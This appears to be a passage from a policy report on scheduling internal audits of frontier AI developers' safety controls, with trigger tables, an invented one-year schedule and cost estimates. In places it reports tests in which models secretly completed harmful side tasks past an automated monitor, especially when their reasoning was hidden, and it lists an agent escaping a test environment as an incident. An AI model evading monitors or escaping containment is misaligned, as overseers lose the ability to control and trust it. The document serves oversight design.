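Some of the edits were minor, but in the April 29 version Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's directors, to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. A March audit of how the company chose reviewers would have been out of date by May.

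OpenAI fits the claim better. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, which examines company documents from 2026, dates the last update to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to April 15, 2025. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) detected a change to that page in September, but only the formatting had changed.

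Documents are an imperfect measure because a company can change who actually makes decisions without editing its policy. Gomez and colleagues point out that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that new teams can depart from established procedures. Twelve months is therefore a defensible maximum interval between governance audits, but the audit should happen sooner if the company changes who can approve or overrule a release.

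### A maximum, a deadline and seven triggers

The reactor rule for emergency plans sets a maximum interval, a deadline after risky changes and indicators that can make a review due early. An AI developer could use the same pattern with shorter times. If its controls go wrong four times as often as a nuclear plant's, the earlier formula for the best interval would halve the time between reviews, from 24 months to 12.

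The ten questions in the two audit checklists can serve as the program elements. The accuracy of test reports, access to weights, test environments and the response to alarms each need an audit at least every six months, because they change quickly or a fault in them could do great harm. The EU Code already has developers check access to unreleased models every six months. The other six elements can go up to 12 months between audits: the match between tested and released versions, the completeness of test runs, thresholds, release decisions, logs and contractors.

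The auditors should examine the affected element within 30 days of a relevant change. The reactor rule allows 12 months, but an AI developer might replace the changed system twice in that time. Two auditors could check a single change in about a week, so 30 days leaves them time to finish other work. The people who run the control should still test it before they use it.

For a new model, the 30 days should start with its first internal use, not its public release. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Starting the 30 days then would usually let the auditors report before the public gets the model, without making the release wait for their approval.

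The thresholds below are proposals, and a developer should adjust them once it has some experience.

| Trigger | What counts | What the auditors examine first |
|---|---|---|
| New capability threshold | A score reaches a threshold or comes within 10% of it | Whether the required safeguards work |
| Changed test harness or training method | Any change that could alter a score or weaken a monitor | Old and new results for the same model |
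| Wider internal use | Twice as many people or automated accounts, or new permissions | Access, logs and the company's own risk report |
| New contractor | First access to weights, or first test run on its systems | Who is responsible for each control |
| Loss of key staff | The accountable manager leaves, or a third of a team leaves within three months | Duties that nobody has taken over |
| Incident | A serious incident or near miss, including one at another developer with a similar system | Earlier warnings, and who received them |
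| Overdue findings | One serious finding 30 days late, or three others 90 days late | Why the repairs have stalled |

A model reaching a new capability threshold can trigger an audit, because the developer may have to rely on safeguards that it has never used before. But the evaluation team decides whether the model has reached the threshold, so a badly run test could hide both the danger and the need for an audit. Letting scores just below the threshold trigger an audit too helps a little.

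A *test harness* is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and records the results. Changing it can raise or lower a score even if the model stays the same. Some changes improve the tests. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic extended its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. But new tests have no track record, so an auditor should ask how the team knows they work.

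A new training method can weaken a control even if the control itself is unchanged. Anthropic tested whether Sonnet 5.5 could secretly do a harmful side task while an automated monitor watched. The model almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, but did better when the monitor could not. If a new training method made the reasoning harder to understand, the same monitor might catch fewer harmful side tasks.

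Wider internal use belongs on the list because testing the model would not reveal it. Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to write a new risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They consider two threats, misbehavior by the AI and misuse by insiders, and examine the means, motive and opportunity for each. Giving a model to 2,000 employees instead of 50 greatly increases the opportunity for misuse, even though the model is the same.

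Checking new contractors can help catch misunderstandings like the one that left Anthropic's test environments connected to the internet. Staff departures matter because a control can depend on something only one person knew, such as which alarms are usually false. Rapid hiring can cause similar problems, so a developer might also treat a team doubling in size as a reason for an audit.

Incidents show where controls fail and can also change how much a company needs them. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models act in unintended ways from "very low" to "low" because the incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A company that trusts its models less depends more on containment and monitoring, so auditors should re-audit those controls soon.

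Overdue findings are easy to prove, and using them to trigger another audit gives the accountable manager a reason to make repairs on time.

To catch problems that don't follow any particular event, the auditors could track the share of departing employees who lose their access within a day, the share of test jobs with a result in the archive, and the share of planted alarms that someone answers within an hour. If any of these shares drops below 95% in a month, the auditors might do the next check early.

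### One year at an invented developer

All the inputs in this example are invented. A developer releases six models every year, at the end of months 1, 3, 4, 7, 9 and 11. A full audit of one program element takes 30 auditor-days, a focused check takes 10, and an auditor works 220 days a year. Each trigger occurs once.

On the mixed schedule, the auditors do full audits at the maximum intervals. They also do a 10-day check at each release, in which they compare the tested model with the released one, look for missing test runs, and read the decision record.

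| Month | Full audits | Trigger | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test environments | None | Release check |
| 2 | Access to weights, completeness of runs | None | None |
| 3 | Alarms | New test harness | Release check |
| 4 | Test reports | New contractor | Release check, contractor check |
| 5 | Thresholds, release decisions | None | None |
| 6 | Logs | Two of five senior testers leave | Check of test runs |
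| 7 | Test environments | All staff get access to a new model | Release check |
| 8 | Access to weights | A model reaches a capability threshold | Check of thresholds and safeguards |
| 9 | Alarms | None | Release check |
| 10 | Test reports | An agent gets out of a test environment | 30-day incident review |
| 11 | Contractors | None | Release check |
| 12 | Match between tested and released versions | Three findings on logs are 90 days late | Check of logs |

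Two of the triggers need no extra work because a full audit is due soon. The month 4 audit of test reports covers the new harness, and the month 8 audit of access to weights covers the wider internal use.

The next table compares this schedule with two simpler ones. The longest times assume that every audit finds the faults present when it takes place.

| Schedule | Audits and checks | Auditor-days | Full-time auditors | Longest time a fault stays unseen |
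|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every element once a year | 10 | 300 | 1.4 | 12 months |
| Every element at every release | 60 | 1,800 | 8.2 | 3 months |
| Mixed | 25 | 550 | 2.5 | 1 month after a recognized trigger, 3 months if a release check covers it, otherwise 6 or 12 months |

Auditing everything at every release is the fastest schedule, but it is hardly practical. Between the releases in months 3 and 4, the auditors would have one month to do 300 days of work, which would take more than 16 people. The schedule also depends on releases, so if the company released nothing for ten months but kept using stronger models internally, there would be no audits during that time.

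The mixed schedule takes 250 more auditor-days than yearly audits. For six of the ten elements, it doesn't shorten the longest time a fault can stay hidden if no trigger or release check reveals it. Its value therefore depends on how many faults follow an event that somebody notices.

By the earlier formula, if audits catch nine faults in ten, the average fault lasts 7.3 months under yearly audits. Under the mixed schedule, it lasts about 5.9 months if no faults follow a trigger and about 3.7 months if half do. These averages apply if faults are spread evenly across the elements and auditors use the full 30 days, and they exclude the release checks. A developer could learn what share of its faults follow a trigger by recording when each fault began and what caused it.

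The totals depend heavily on how long each audit takes. If full audits and the incident review took 100 days each, like the longer audits in Gomez and colleagues' illustrative plan, the yearly schedule would need 1,000 auditor-days, the mixed schedule 1,600 and the per-release schedule 6,000. A developer that couldn't staff the mixed schedule should first narrow each audit to the tests most likely to reveal a serious fault, and lengthen the intervals only if that isn't enough.

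A real plan also needs some margin before each limit. Planning for intervals of five and a half months instead of six, and 11 months instead of 12, would add about one full audit a year.

### What automated checks can replace

*Continuous auditing* means using software to test controls constantly or almost constantly. It works best where a record is either right or wrong. For example, software can compare the list of former employees with the list of people who can access the model weights, look for test jobs that have no archived result, and try a harmless outside connection from every test environment each night. If an employee leaves and keeps access, a nightly comparison would reveal it within a day. A six-monthly audit that catches nine faults in ten would take 3.7 months on average to find it.

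A second benefit, according to Gomez and colleagues, is that software can collect evidence directly, so auditors ask staff for fewer logs and demonstrations. But the software is expensive to build and maintain, many audit teams lack the skills, and it has to handle large amounts of sensitive data securely.

Automated checks could replace much of the record-matching in the example, including perhaps half of each release check. Auditors would still have to interview people and repeat tests to judge whether a threshold is sensible, whether testers tried hard enough to get a dangerous result, and whether a manager discouraged an engineer from objecting.

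Software also misses anything not on its list. If a contractor sets up a thirteenth type of test environment and nobody registers it, the nightly connection test will still report that all 12 types passed. A scheduled audit should therefore start by checking that the list is complete, using a source such as the company's computing bills.

Auditors should also retest AI monitors that read other models' work whenever a substantially stronger model is introduced, because a monitor that works well on one model may do badly on the next. In one Anthropic test, Opus 5.5 completed a harmful side task without the monitor catching it 49% of the time when its reasoning was hidden, compared with 6% for Haiku 5.5. Haiku's rate was lower partly because it often declined to try.

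It also matters who runs the software. If the security team runs it, the results are a self-assessment, however often they arrive. If the auditors run it and the security team comes to rely on its warnings, the auditors are operating a control they should be checking. It is safest for the security team to have its own alarms and for the auditors to run separate tests and report failures. Brundage and colleagues want outside audits eventually to include continuous verification that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. Ordinary monitoring software can't do that, because the developer controls the data it receives.

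### Postponing an audit

The board committee that approves the audit plan should decide whether to delay an audit, not an executive whose bonus may depend on the next release. A coming release is a weak reason to postpone, since a developer with six releases a year could always give it. An incident is a better reason because the engineers the auditors need may be busy containing it. Even then, the auditors can copy the logs and messages in the first few days, before they are routinely deleted, and hold the interviews later. The committee might allow one delay of up to 30 days for each audit, without moving the next audit's due date.

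Audits can be delayed even when nobody asks to postpone them. Gomez and colleagues warn that ad hoc reviews take auditors away from planned work, so a busy year can push scheduled audits past their limits. In the example, three auditors have 660 days for 550 days of work, which leaves time for a second incident. Two auditors would have only 440 days and would have to drop a fifth of the work, probably the audits that seemed least urgent. The chief auditor should tell the committee which audits will be dropped before they become overdue.

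### Checking that triggers were honored

The developer should keep a register of every possible trigger for a check, so that a board or regulator can see whether somebody ignored one. A list of completed checks would not show this, because an ignored trigger produces no check. For each event, the register should give the date it happened, the date someone noticed it, the decision, the person who made it and the date of any check. It should include events that someone considered too minor for an audit, since those decisions are the most worth questioning.

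A reviewer can then compare the register with records from departments that have no stake in the outcome. Payroll records show who left and when, purchasing records show when a contractor started, and the code history shows each change to the test harness. If one event in five is missing from the register, a random sample of 14 events has about a 96% chance of including at least one missing event.

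Regulators can do part of this from public information. Between February 24 and September 22, 2026, Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy and released at least five models. A regulator could ask for the register entry on each of these events. The company could reasonably record that a minor edit needed no audit, but it would need to explain a missing entry for a new model.

This works less well for wider internal use, because outsiders may never hear about it. The board's best source is probably the system that grants access. The board could ask for a monthly count of the people and automated accounts that can use each unreleased model, and look for sudden increases.

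### The burden on safety staff

The most serious objection to frequent audits is that they take time from the people who keep the models safe. Gomez and colleagues say that developers will be limited by their staff's time as well as by a shortage of auditors. Each audit involves interviews, document requests, demonstrations and repairs to track, and the evaluation and security teams do most of this work. Too many audits can also cause what Schuett calls "assurance fatigue", and tired staff may start answering quickly rather than carefully.

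To estimate the burden, suppose that each auditor-day takes up half a day of the audited staff's time, and that the two teams have 40 people who each work 220 days a year. Yearly audits would take 1.7% of the teams' time, the mixed schedule 3.1%, and audits at every release 10%. But the work would not be spread evenly. If half of it fell on the five people who know the systems best, the mixed schedule would take about 12% of their time, and audits at every release about 40%. Losing 40% of its best testers' time could make a company less safe.

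An eighth is still a lot, but a developer can reduce it. Auditors can avoid the last two weeks before a release and reuse existing evidence. Outside evaluators including METR tested Opus 5.5 before its release, and auditors can answer many of their questions using the material a company prepares for such evaluators. From 2028, developers in Illinois could time their internal audits so that the same records also serve for the yearly outside audit.

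The developer should measure the hours each person spends on audits and report them to the board with the audit findings. If the burden on the five experts stays high, the developer should train more people to do their work before lengthening the interval between any audits. It would need those people anyway if one of the five left.
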